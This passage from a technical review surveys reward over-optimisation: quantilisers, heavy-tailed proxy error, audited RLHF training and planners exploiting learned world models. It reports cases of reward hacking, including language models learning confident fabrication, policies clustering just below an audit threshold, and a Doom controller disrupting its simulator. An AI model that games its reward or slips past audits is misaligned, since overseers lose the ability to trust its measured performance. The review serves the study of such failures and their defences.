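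Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out the property behind the guarantee. If $Q$ is the quantiliser's policy, then $Q(a) \le \pi_0(a)/q$ for every action, because the quantiliser either drops an action or multiplies its probability by at most $1/q$. For any cost $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \sum_a \frac{\pi_0(a)}{q}\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

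If a disaster has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0, the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. If the reference policy causes a disaster once in 100,000 actions and $q = 0.01$, the quantiliser causes at most one in 1,000. This limit holds even if the analyst doesn't know which actions are disastrous. The worst case occurs when the model overrates the disastrous actions so much that all of them are in the top 1 per cent.

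A limit on KL divergence gives much weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantiliser does, because it restricts an average over all actions rather than the largest change in any one action's probability. A quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ is 4.6 nats from its reference policy and can raise a disaster rate of 1 in 100,000 to at most 1 in 1,000. A different policy only 0.06 nats from the reference could raise it to 1 in 100.

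Taylor also proved that the quantiliser is optimal among policies with this kind of guarantee. If the analyst knows only the reference policy's average cost, all of that cost might come from the action whose probability a new policy multiplies most. To guarantee a cost of at most $1/q$ times the reference cost, the new policy must therefore multiply no action's probability by more than $1/q$. Within that limit, a policy gets the highest predicted value by giving the best-scoring actions as much probability as it can, which is what a quantiliser does.

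### Objections to quantilisers

The guarantee is useful only if the reference policy is safe. If one in 500 of its actions is disastrous, the bound on the probability of disaster for $q = 0.01$ is 20 per cent. A very low rate is also hard to verify. To be 95 per cent confident that disasters occur less than once in 100,000 actions, someone would have to watch about 300,000 actions without seeing any. And if the reference policy is a learned imitation of people, it may give small probabilities to actions that no person would take, and the quantiliser can multiply those probabilities by $1/q$.

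The risk of disaster grows with repeated use. Over 1,000 independent decisions, a disaster rate of 1 in 100,000 gives about a 1 per cent chance of at least one disaster, while a rate of 1 in 1,000 gives a 63 per cent chance. If each step in a sequence depends on the last, using a quantiliser at every step can multiply the probability of a particular sequence by $1/q$ each time, or by 100,000 over five steps with $q = 0.1$. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilisers do poorly in repeated games, and also when the reference policy's ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

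*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantiliser becomes more capable than the generative model it samples from only by becoming more dangerous. A smaller $q$ gives higher-scoring actions but a weaker guarantee. The paper also objects that a quantiliser needs a lot of computation. A simple implementation with $q = 0.01$ generates about 100 candidates for every one it keeps.

The guarantee also assumes that costs are never negative, which means that a learned model never underrates an action. If the model's average overestimate on the reference policy is $k$, the quantiliser's true average value is at most $k/q$ below its predicted average. Carey extends this to models that may underrate an action by up to $c$, and the limit becomes $k/q + (1-q)c/q$. With $q = 0.01$, $k = 0.01$ and $c = 0.1$, it rises from 1 to 10.9, because small underestimates of common actions could cancel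 out much larger overestimates of rare ones in the average. If the model can underrate actions without limit but overrate them only by a limited amount, either copying the reference policy or taking the highest-scoring action has a better guarantee than a quantiliser.

Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately poor proxy. In one, a hopping robot was rewarded for leaning forward, although the real goal was to stay upright and travel. In another, a car was rewarded for moving right instead of for reaching the finish. In the third, a pinball player could score points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers learned from 380 to 3,835 human demonstrations per task. In all three tasks, ordinary reinforcement learning earned high proxy rewards but did badly on the real goal. The quantilisers did better.

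The quantiliser with $q = 0.01$ did substantially better than copying all the demonstrations on the hopping robot, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than copying on the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task to which Taylor's guarantee applied. The guarantee covers an exact quantiliser, while Carey's quantilisers were neural networks trained on a limited sample of demonstrations. The experiments therefore show that a quantiliser can avoid the failures of a strong search, but not that it reliably improves on the people it imitates.

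### When the proxy's error has a heavy tail

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can have a very high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence while achieving nothing useful. The result depends on how often extreme proxy scores occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than every exponential, so that $e^{st}\Pr(X>t)$ grows without limit for every $s > 0$.

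Their proof uses a policy that is almost identical to the reference but gives scores above a high threshold $t$ with probability $c/t$. Each such score is worth more than $t$, so the average proxy reward rises by at least about $c$. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(X>t)}.$$

For a heavy-tailed proxy, the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$, so the expression shrinks to zero. The table lists the KL divergence needed to raise the average proxy reward by about 10 or more in this way.

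| Probability of a score above $t$ under the reference policy | Threshold of 1,000 | Threshold of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, $t^{-3}$ | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| Exponential tail, $e^{-t}$ | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |
| Normal distribution with standard deviation 1 | 5,000 nats | 5,000,000 nats |

In the heavy-tailed case with the higher threshold, the policy behaves normally except once in 100,000 answers. If the true value is light-tailed, such rare answers hardly affect its average. Kwa and colleagues show that the proxy reward can grow without limit while the KL divergence falls to zero and the true value ends up no higher than the reference policy's. The formula for the best KL-penalised policy also fails, because $Z$ is infinite for every $\lambda$.

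The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which may also increase the true value. They think failure is more likely when developers hold the KL divergence at a fixed target. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by making its rare exploits more extreme, and it can free up KL divergence for this by letting ordinary answers get worse. Bounding the reward rules out this problem but can introduce another. For example, if a trading system's reward is capped, a huge loss may be penalised no more than a large one.

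If the true value and the error are independent and light-tailed, and the true value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the true value grow without limit. Without independence, this can fail even when the error is unbiased and light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider a case in which true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and scores are exact except for answers whose true value is within 1 of the average, which get noise with a standard deviation of 2. A very high score then almost always comes from one of these middling answers with a large positive error. As the required score rises, the average true value of the selected answers therefore levels off at about 1 or less.

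Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and 16,000 texts written by a chat model with the larger one. The smaller model's scores were approximately normally distributed, as were the larger model's scores for the chat model's texts. The larger model's scores for random tokens were harder to interpret, because one outlier could have come from a heavy tail.

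They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for the chat model's texts, but the chat model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it for 1 per cent of answers would take 13.35 nats and raise the average score by only about 0.02. They therefore found no sign of the catastrophic case in these two models, although a better search might have found higher scores, and other reward models may differ. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the true reward fell in Gao and colleagues' experiments because the errors depended on the quality of the answer, though a heavy tail in those reward models could also explain it.

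### Optimism when mistakes can be corrected

All these limits are for people who must act on a fixed dataset. When they can measure and choose again, the usual advice is to rank actions by an upper confidence bound,

$$U(a) = \hat f(a) + \kappa\,\sigma(a),$$

which favours uncertain actions. An overrated action then gets tried, and its poor result corrects the model. An underrated action might never get tried, so its error could remain for good.

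If every true value is within $\kappa\sigma$ of its prediction, and $a_U$ is the action with the highest upper bound, then for the truly best action $a^\circ$,

$$f(a^\circ) \le U(a^\circ) \le U(a_U) \le f(a_U) + 2\kappa\,\sigma(a_U).$$

The loss from trying $a_U$ is therefore at most $2\kappa\sigma(a_U)$. This loss can be large only if the result was very uncertain, and measuring the result reduces that uncertainty for later choices. Offline, the uncertainty at the chosen action never shrinks, and a pessimistic choice is safer because its guarantee depends only on the uncertainty at the comparison action, which is small for a familiar baseline.

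Suppose each use of a new design will turn out either 0.8 better than the baseline or 1.4 worse, and the plan covers 1,000 uses. If the user must commit to one option for all 1,000, the new design is worth choosing only if it has at least a 64 per cent chance of being better. If the user can try it once, measure the result accurately and go back to the baseline, a bad design loses 1.4 in total and a good one gains 800. The new design is then worth trying if its chance of being better is above about 0.17 per cent.

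The argument assumes that the user can recover from a bad trial. If one failure could kill a patient or destroy a plant, caution is appropriate even when there will be many later choices. The trial also has to measure the real goal. If the call centre tried the hurried script and counted only closed calls, it would find 12 an hour and conclude that the script had worked.

### Repeated rounds of design and testing

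A trust region can grow or shrink as new results come in. On the farm, the line predicts that raising the dose by 20 adds 0.8 to the yield. The farmer could try 60, then 80, then 100, measuring changes of 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2. The shrinking gains show that the line is becoming unreliable, and after the fall at 100 the farmer would return to 80, which is the best dose. No trial yields less than 5.0, whereas the originally recommended dose of 160 would yield only 2.0. Robot planners can retrain their world models in rounds too.

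In laboratory design, each round usually tests a batch. Testing only the designs with the highest predictions concentrates the new data where the model already predicts success. Damani and colleagues suggest instead testing some designs from each of several ranges of the density ratio, which uses part of the budget to find out where the predictions stop being accurate. A laboratory that needs one good product soon may not want to spend part of its budget this way.

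New measurements are noisy too, so the optimiser's curse also applies when someone picks the best result in a batch. Measuring the chosen action again, with independent noise, gives an unbiased estimate of its value.

Repeated rounds can also help with reward models. People rate answers from the latest policy, and developers retrain the reward model on those ratings before optimising again. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) found that over-optimisation shrinks with each round, but by less each time.

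### Confidence statements for selected designs

Before testing a design, an analyst may want a range that contains its true value with, say, 95 per cent probability. Conformal prediction produces such ranges from the model's errors on held-out cases. If 95 per cent of those errors are smaller than 0.3, the range is the prediction plus or minus 0.3, adjusted slightly for sample size. The method works for any distribution of errors, provided the new case resembles the held-out ones.

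A recommended design violates that assumption because the training data determined the model, which determined the design. Researchers call this feedback covariate shift. In 2022, Fannjiang and colleagues extended conformal prediction to handle it by weighting each measured case by how likely the design procedure would be to propose it. As Damani and colleagues explain, an analyst can then limit the search to designs with reliable predictions, but the method takes a lot of computation.

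If the recommended doses on the farm are spread evenly between 58 and 60, the weighting counts only held-out fields in that range, which is one field in 20. A 95 per cent range requires at least 19 relevant errors, so the analyst needs about 380 held-out fields. At a dose of 160 no field counts, and the range is infinitely wide. An infinitely wide range is more informative than the ensemble of straight lines, which agreed closely on a prediction that was too high by 7. However, calculating the weights requires the density ratio, and an estimate of it may be poor where it matters most.

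In 2025 Fannjiang and Park used similar weights to choose among design methods. The analyst defines success, for example as at least 10 per cent of designs exceeding a target, and their procedure selects the methods likely to achieve it, or none if it finds no such method. If the density ratios are known, the selected methods are guaranteed to succeed with high probability.

### Judging by a scorer the search never used

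Scoring the results with a separate model takes less work than measuring them again, but this check is informative only while the separate model has no influence on the choice. If a developer trains 20 equally good policies and keeps the one that the separate model scores highest, that score will be too high by an average of 1.87 standard deviations of its noise. The developer then needs another scorer, one that played no part in the choice, to check the chosen policy fairly.

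Targeted tests can reveal errors that don't show up in an overall accuracy figure. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from Qwen and one from Llama, two families of open language models. Both correctly predicted 79.8 per cent of held-out preferences. They then optimised language models against each reward model and asked the optimised models about 300 nonexistent studies, laws, towns and other things. A separate language model judged whether the answers presented invented details as fact.

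The language models did this in 83 and 95 per cent of cases before optimisation, and in 97 and 100 per cent after optimisation against the Qwen reward model. After optimisation against the Llama reward model, the figures fell to 17 and 30 per cent, but these models also left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Neither reward model checked facts. The Qwen model gave higher scores to confident details, while the Llama model gave higher scores to answers that explained how to look something up.

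### Auditing some answers during training

In an October 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues also tested a way to make sparing use of a scorer that needs a lot of compute. They trained a Qwen language model with 1.7 billion parameters against a reward model of the same size, with a KL penalty. Training took 600 steps, each with 64 questions and eight answers per question, or about 307,000 answers in total. The gold score was the average score from two larger reward models, each with about 8 billion parameters. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale and defined an answer's rent as its proxy score minus its gold score.

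With probability $p$, an answer gets an audit. Instead of the proxy score, it then receives

$$R = z_g - F\max(0,\ \rho - \tau),$$

where $z_g$ is the gold score, $\rho$ is the rent, $F$ is the size of the fine and $\tau$ is a tolerance that 10 per cent of the original model's answers exceeded. For example, with a proxy score of 2.0, a gold score of 0.5 and a tolerance of 0.5, the rent is 1.5. Without an audit, the answer earns 2.0. With an audit and $F = 20$, it earns 0.5 − 20 = −19.5.

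Wang and colleagues compared rare, severe audits with frequent, mild ones, keeping $pF = 1$ so that the expected fine for a given rent was the same. Because the audits brought the gold score into training, it became a poor measure of the result. The main measure was therefore how often two language models from a third family, Gemma, preferred the final model's answers to the original model's on 300 questions. In the table, unsupported gain is the share of the rise in the proxy score that was not matched by a rise in the gold score. It is negative when the gold score rose more than the proxy score.

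| Training condition | Share of answers audited | Judges' win rate | Gold score | Unsupported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 66.6% | 1.67 | 41% |
| Audits without fines | 5% | 68.0% | 1.73 | 37% |
| Random audits, fine of 50 | 2% | 67.2% | 1.72 | 20% |
| Random audits, fine of 20 | 5% | 70.9% | 1.71 | 21% |
| Random audits, fine of 5 | 20% | 71.4% | 1.90 | 11% |
| Targeted audits, fine of 20 | 8.2% | 73.1% | 1.67 | 5% |
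| Gold score for every answer | 100% | 75.7% | 2.24 | −26% |

Among the three kinds of random audit with fines, the win rate rose by an estimated 3.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in audit frequency (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of the rise came as the share of answers audited went from 2 to 5 per cent. Rare audits with severe fines halved the unsupported gain but barely improved the answers. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to unstable training, since a few answers with huge fines dominated some updates. Auditing 5 per cent of answers without fines added only 1.4 points, so the fines probably mattered more than the extra gold scores.

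Targeted auditing checked an answer whenever its proxy score exceeded the score from a reward model of another family by more than a set amount. It produced the highest win rate of any partial audit but used more audits than planned, because the two models' scores diverged further as training went on. Per thousand audits, targeted and random checks at the 5 per cent setting improved the win rate by about the same amount, 0.26 and 0.28 points respectively.

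The two measures of quality, the judges' win rate and the gold score, don't agree well. Targeted audits raised the win rate by 6.5 points but left the gold score at 1.67. In another condition, where the researchers rewarded each answer with the lower score from two reward models of different families, the gold score rose to 1.78 but the win rate fell to 61.4 per cent. The judges agreed with the gold score on about 86 per cent of test pairs, so they are useful but imperfect stand-ins for people. The experiment used only one small language model, with two or three runs per condition. It supports frequent mild audits over rare severe ones in this setting, but it doesn't show how well the audits would work with human judgements.

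The search can also optimise against an audit rule. With targeted audits, 3.7 per cent more answers than expected fell just below the threshold for a check, compared with 0.1 per cent with random audits, which have no threshold for a policy to stay below. The 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from −0.2 to 7.6 percentage points, so the excess may be due to chance.

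## Control systems and learned dynamics

The controller of a robot or a cooling plant makes a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation for the next. To choose a sequence of actions, engineers can use a world model, which predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. *World Models* (Zidan, Pan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the uses of such models in robotics, self-driving cars and games, and lists errors that compound from one prediction to the next among the field's persistent problems.

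### Planning by repeated prediction

Let $h$ be the true dynamics, so that the next state is $s_{t+1} = h(s_t, a_t)$, and let $\hat h$ be the world model. To test a plan of $H$ actions, a planner starts from the current state and feeds each predicted state back into the model:

$$\hat s_{t+1} = \hat h(\hat s_t, a_t).$$

The planner calculates a cost from the predicted state after $H$ steps, such as the squared distance from the goal. It then searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost. The chosen action $a^*$ is now a whole plan, and a plan is overrated if its predicted cost is lower than its true cost.

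A planner can search by following the gradient of the predicted cost or by using the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples perhaps 300 plans, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, samples new plans around those 30, and repeats. Many controllers use model predictive control, in which they carry out only the first few actions of the resulting plan, observe the new state and plan again.

Small errors can build up along a plan because each prediction starts from a slightly wrong state. Let $d_t$ be the distance between the predicted and the true state at step $t$. Suppose that the model's error in a single step is at most $\epsilon$, and that the true dynamics multiply the distance between two states by at most $L$. Then

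$$d_{t+1} \;\le\; \|\hat h(\hat s_t,a_t) - h(\hat s_t,a_t)\| + \|h(\hat s_t,a_t) - h(s_t,a_t)\| \;\le\; \epsilon + L\,d_t.$$

The first term is the new error and the second is the old error carried forward. After $H$ steps the total error is at most $\epsilon(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1})$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and a plan of 25 steps, this bound is 0.05 for $L = 0.8$, 0.25 for $L = 1$ and 4.7 for $L = 1.2$. A room that drifts back to the outside temperature has an $L$ below 1, so old errors fade. A pole balanced on its end has an $L$ above 1, so a tiny error in its predicted angle soon becomes a large one.

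This limit requires the one-step error to stay below $\epsilon$ at every state on the plan's predicted path. A low held-out error doesn't guarantee that, and the coverage bound doesn't limit the error if the plan reaches states outside the data. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) describes how a search can take the model into states that its training data rarely or never contained, where its errors are large from the start.

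### A policy that worked only in the learned game

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration using a scene from the computer game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs across a room and the player dodges them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and the task counts as solved if the average over 100 games exceeds 750.

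Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games by a player that moved at random. They trained one neural network to compress each picture into a short list of numbers and another to predict the next list, along with whether the player would die. Together, the two networks could simulate the game. They then used CMA-ES to train a small controller entirely inside the simulation and put it into the real game.

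In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing at all during some games. If a fireball began to form, the controller moved in a way that extinguished it. These movements do not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read the world model's internal memory as well as the predicted pictures, which made it easier to find movements that disrupted the simulation.

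As a remedy, they made the simulation more random. The second network predicts a probability distribution over next states, and a setting called the temperature determines how widely the simulation samples from it. The next table compares the average scores of controllers trained at different temperatures.

| Temperature | Score in the learned game | Score in the real game | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
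| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 | 1,893 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 | 1,864 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 | 277 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 | none |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 | none |

A player that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the controllers with almost perfect simulated scores. At a temperature of 1.15, the real score was higher than the simulated one and well above the previous best of 820, although its spread between games was large, at 556.

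*World Models* (2018), an earlier version of the paper, reports that at the lowest temperature the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. Every controller could survive to the end without an exploit, so those that could dodge scored no better. At higher temperatures fireballs appear, and the next state is partly random, so a trick that depends on a precise sequence of simulated states is less reliable. Too much randomness makes the simulated game so hard that the controller learns little.

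Ha and Schmidhuber could not have chosen the best temperature from the simulated scores alone. The temperature with the highest simulated score had the lowest real score, and the one with the highest real score had the second-lowest simulated score. They compared the temperatures by playing the real game, which someone working offline couldn't do.

### Longer searches that lose solved problems

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether current world models still have this problem. They used three published models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM, which turn each camera image into a list of features and predict how the features will change. The planner looks for actions whose predicted final features are close to those of a goal image. This resembles a search for an adversarial image, except that the planner changes actions instead of pixels and aims for the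 goal instead of a wrong label.

In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door to get from one room to another. Tian and colleagues tested DINO-WM on 148 such problems. Each plan had 25 actions, in five blocks of five, and the model made one prediction per block. CEM ran for 30 iterations, and they carried out its current plan in the simulator after every iteration instead of only at the end.

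The share of successful plans peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations and fell to 0.39 after 30. In a longer run, it fell to 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so later plans scored better under the model. The actual distance remaining between the agent and the goal shrank at first, then grew after the eleventh iteration.

CEM found a working plan at some point in its search for 122 of the 148 problems, but its final plan failed on 64 of those 122, or 52 per cent. Tian and colleagues call this percentage the adversarial rate. On 61 of the 64 problems, they could compare the predicted costs of the failing final plan and an earlier working plan, and the failing plan's was lower every time.

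They repeated the test on other tasks and with a second planner, MPPI, which averages the sampled plans and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost. Cube involves moving a cube with a robot arm, TwoRoom is another task with two rooms and a door, Reacher uses a jointed arm, PushT involves pushing a T-shaped block, and PointMaze involves steering a ball through a maze. The table's last two columns give the final plan's success rate, first for the planner alone and then with a repair called the round-trip check.

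| World model | Task | Planner | Problems solved at some point | Lost by the final plan | Success, planner alone | Success with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | Wall | MPPI | 111 | 68% | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| DINO-WM | Wall | CEM | 122 | 52% | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| LeWM | Reacher | CEM | 137 | 47% | 0.37 | 0.41 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | MPPI | 110 | 32% | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| LeWM | Cube | MPPI | 151 | 17% | 0.62 | 0.72 |
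| LeWM | Cube | CEM | 152 | 16% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| JEPA-WM | Wall | CEM | 104 | 14% | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| LeWM | PushT | CEM | 178 | 8% | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | CEM | 165 | 7% | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| LeWM | TwoRoom | MPPI | 185 | 7% | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| JEPA-WM | PushT | CEM | 48 | 6% | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| DINO-WM | PushT | CEM | 46 | 0% | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| DINO-WM | PointMaze | CEM | 50 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

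For MPPI, the losses refer to the averaged plan and the success rates to a sampled one.

Seven of the 13 combinations lost between 14 and 68 per cent of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8 per cent. The seven include all three world models and both planners. CEM with DINO-WM, however, lost nothing on PushT or PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues had described CEM as more robust than gradient search because its predicted and true costs stayed close together. They measured this with DINO-WM on PointMaze, where Tian and colleagues found that CEM lost nothing, so the two results are compatible.

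### Why limits and novelty scores missed the bad plans

Some of the failing plans used actions larger than any in the training data. Clipping actions to the observed range helped on Wall, where the adversarial rate fell from 52 to 37 per cent and success rose from 0.39 to 0.52. On Cube the adversarial rate stayed at 16 per cent, because only 3 per cent of the actions had been out of range. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicted. On TwoRoom, clipping cut the adversarial rate from 7 to 1 per cent but also lowered success from 0.77 to 0.70.

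Tian and colleagues then tried to detect the failing plans from the model's own predictions. They evaluated each detection score by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random failing plan as more suspicious than a random working one. Guessing gives 0.5. The predicted cost had an AUC of 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example had AUCs of 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty scores had 0.56 and 0.63.

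Novelty scores flag predicted states that differ from the training data. But the search selects plans whose predicted final state resembles the goal, which is an ordinary state. On Wall, the failing plans were unusual, yet the predicted final states of all but one were as close to the training data as real images are.

### Checking a plan against its own prediction

The round-trip check tests whether the planned actions match the predicted states. A small neural network, trained on the world model's original data, takes two consecutive states and estimates the actions that led from one to the other. If a plan contains large actions but the predicted states show only a small movement, the estimate will differ from the plan.

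The states at the start and end of a block don't determine all five actions between them. An agent that moves right by 1 unit five times ends in the same place as one that moves right by 3, 2, 0, 0 and 0 units. The network therefore estimates only the sum, which is 5 in both cases. On TwoRoom it predicted these sums with an $R^2$ of 0.96, while a network that predicted the separate actions had an $R^2$ of −0.04, slightly worse than always guessing the average.

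Let $r(a)$ be the average squared difference between the planned and estimated sums in plan $a$, and $\hat c(a)$ its predicted cost. The planner then minimises

$$\hat c(a) + \lambda\, r(a),$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the check. In each iteration, the planner rescales $\lambda$ so that the penalty and the predicted cost vary by comparable amounts across the candidates.

Suppose a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.2 and a mismatch of 1.0, while a working plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 and a mismatch of 0.1. Without the check, the planner picks the failing plan. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the totals are 0.70 and 0.55, so it picks the working plan. Any $\lambda$ above 1/3 gives the same result. Bad plans must have a mismatch large enough to outweigh their advantage in predicted cost, but the check doesn't have to identify every bad plan.

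With the check, CEM's success on Wall rose from 0.39 to 0.76 and its adversarial rate fell from 52 to 10 per cent. Stopping the ordinary search at its best iteration would have achieved 0.56. An earlier method that compares the separate actions instead of their sums reached 0.64. The world model needed no retraining, and planning took 0.2 per cent longer on Wall and 3.1 per cent longer on Cube.

The check also made predicted costs a better guide to true costs late in the search. Tian and colleagues carried out 50 candidate plans from the same iteration and compared their predicted and true costs. In the ordinary search, about 85 per cent of a predicted difference between two plans was real at iteration 10, but only 44 per cent was real at iteration 20, so by then the planner was choosing mostly on the model's errors. With the check, the figure at iteration 20 was 80 per cent.

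The check improved success in all seven combinations with large losses, and five of the improvements were statistically significant. It lowered success in five of the other six, including JEPA-WM on PushT, where success fell from 0.67 to 0.52. Tian and colleagues recommend not adding the check to such planners. To identify which planners need it, they suggest running about 50 separate problems and carrying out the plan after every iteration, which requires a simulator or a system that can survive failed plans.

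A longer search can still weaken the protection. When CEM ran for 60 iterations with the check, success fell from 0.76 to 0.65 on Wall, although it rose from 0.79 to 0.82 on Cube. The check uses a learned network to compute the mismatch, and a search can exploit that network's errors too. The check could also miss a false prediction in which the movement matches the action, such as an agent walking through a solid wall at its normal speed.

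Much of the trouble on Wall, the most dramatic example of a search exploiting its world model's errors, came from a mistake in the training data. The agent moves two units per unit of action in the images, but only one in the positions stored with them. DINO-WM learned both rates and underestimated by half how far an action changes the agent's position, and the failing plans used actions that were too large. Ordinary testing missed the problem because the model's validation error looked normal. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, CEM succeeded on 0.82 of the problems without the check, and its adversarial rate was 5 per cent. With the same extra training on the original positions, it succeeded on only 0.42 of a smaller set of 50 problems.

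Replanning reduced the damage. When the agent on Wall could make a second plan after seeing where the first had taken it, CEM solved 88% of the problems on its own and 89% with the check. That protocol also stopped each search after 10 iterations, before the plans got worse. A second plan helps only if the first hasn't made a mistake that the second can't correct. On Cube, where the agent also made two plans, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.

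### Penalties and retraining for world models

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, apply pessimism to world models. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward at every step,

$$\tilde r(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how uncertain the model is about what happens after action $a$ in state $s$. If a familiar route has a predicted total reward of 10 and a shortcut has 15, but two steps of the shortcut have an uncertainty of 3 each, then with $\lambda = 1$ the shortcut's total drops to 9 and the planner takes the familiar route.

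When a step's uncertainty exceeds a chosen level, MOReL moves the simulated system into a low-reward state that it can't leave, so a policy can't gain from whatever the model predicts beyond that point. In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026) note that both methods have a drawback, because a policy that avoids uncertain states can't generalise beyond familiar ones.

Tian and colleagues tried a penalty of this kind on Wall, based on disagreement among five versions of DINO-WM. Success rose from 0.39 to 0.61, compared with 0.76 for the round-trip check. The faulty position labels may explain why the penalty did no better, since models trained on the same wrong labels tend to predict the same wrong movement.

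Another option is to correct the model where the planner uses it. Agrawal and colleagues ran a gradient-based planner's plans in a simulator, recorded the resulting states, and trained DINO-WM further on this data. The data came from states the planner tends to reach, so the training should have fixed the errors the planner was exploiting.

It helped on only one of three tasks. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adversarial training, which needs no simulator. For each recorded step, they changed the state and action slightly in the direction that most increased the model's prediction error, then trained the model to predict the original next state. The next table gives the percentage of problems solved when the controller replanned after every action.

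| Task | Gradient search, original model | After retraining on its own plans | After adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76 | 76 | 92 | 92 |
| PointMaze | 68 | 88 | 98 | 92 |
| Wall | 80 | 80 | 96 | 82 |
| Reacher | 42 | not tested | 76 | 66 |

Each figure comes from 50 problems, so differences of a few points mean little, but the gains from adversarial training are larger than that. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that missing data was not the main problem for gradient search. The predicted cost had many small dips that could trap the search. Adversarial training smoothed them out, while retraining on the planner's own trajectories hardly changed them. The retraining used between 500 and 6,000 new trajectories and one pass through the data, and more rounds might have worked better. Adversarial training teaches the model that slightly different states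 and actions have the same result. This is false for large changes, and success on Wall fell when the changes to the state were too big.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose asking people which of two simulated sequences looks more physically realistic, and training the world model on the answers. The question has to be about realism because someone judging success may prefer a sequence in which the agent reaches its goal by cutting through the wall of a maze, and so reinforce the model's error. Their method, RENEW, asks mostly about states where the models in an ensemble disagree. In mazes of 10 by 10 cells, 1,600 comparisons chosen this way raised the share of correctly predicted steps from 87.6 to 97.2 per cent, while the same number from uniformly chosen states raised it to 93.2. A program that knew the true dynamics made these comparisons, so the result doesn't show how well people would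 do. Each comparison also carries little information, and training a model from scratch took about a million of them to match roughly a thousand recorded steps.

### Rankings that the model reverses

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition of model exploitation. Let $J_T(\pi)$ be the average total reward of policy $\pi$ when the dynamics are $T$, and let $T'$ be a world model of $T$. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies for which

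$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{T'}(\pi') > J_{T'}(\pi).$$

In other words, the policy that does better in the real system does worse in the world model. The definition does not measure how accurate the predicted rewards are, because an error that is the same for every policy cancels when the policies are compared.

The definition adapts one for reward hacking by Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in which the dynamics stay the same and two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders. Reward hacking in this sense concerns a proxy for the goal, while model exploitation concerns a wrong prediction of what happens. For every exploitable pair of dynamics, there is a second reward function that reverses the ranking of the same two policies under the true dynamics. The converse is not true. If one reward function rewards pressing a left button and another rewards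 pressing a right one, they rank the policies "always left" and "always right" in opposite orders, but no error about the dynamics could reverse the ranking, because the reward doesn't depend on what happens next.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that some reversal is almost unavoidable when the set of policies is large enough. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy set with at least one policy whose action probabilities can all vary slightly in any direction. Under these assumptions, every pair of dynamics is exploitable unless both rank all the policies identically or one gives every policy the same value.

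The proof compares the gradients of the total reward under the real system and the world model. At any policy, the gradient is the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise the total reward fastest. Suppose it is (1, 0) for the real system and (1, 1) for the world model. A small step in the direction (1, −2) then changes the real reward at a rate of 1 and the predicted reward at a rate of 1 − 2 = −1, so the new policy is better in reality but worse in the model, which is a reversal. To rule out reversals, the two gradients must point in the same direction at every policy. Because each total reward is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, agreement throughout even a small region forces the two rankings to be identical everywhere.

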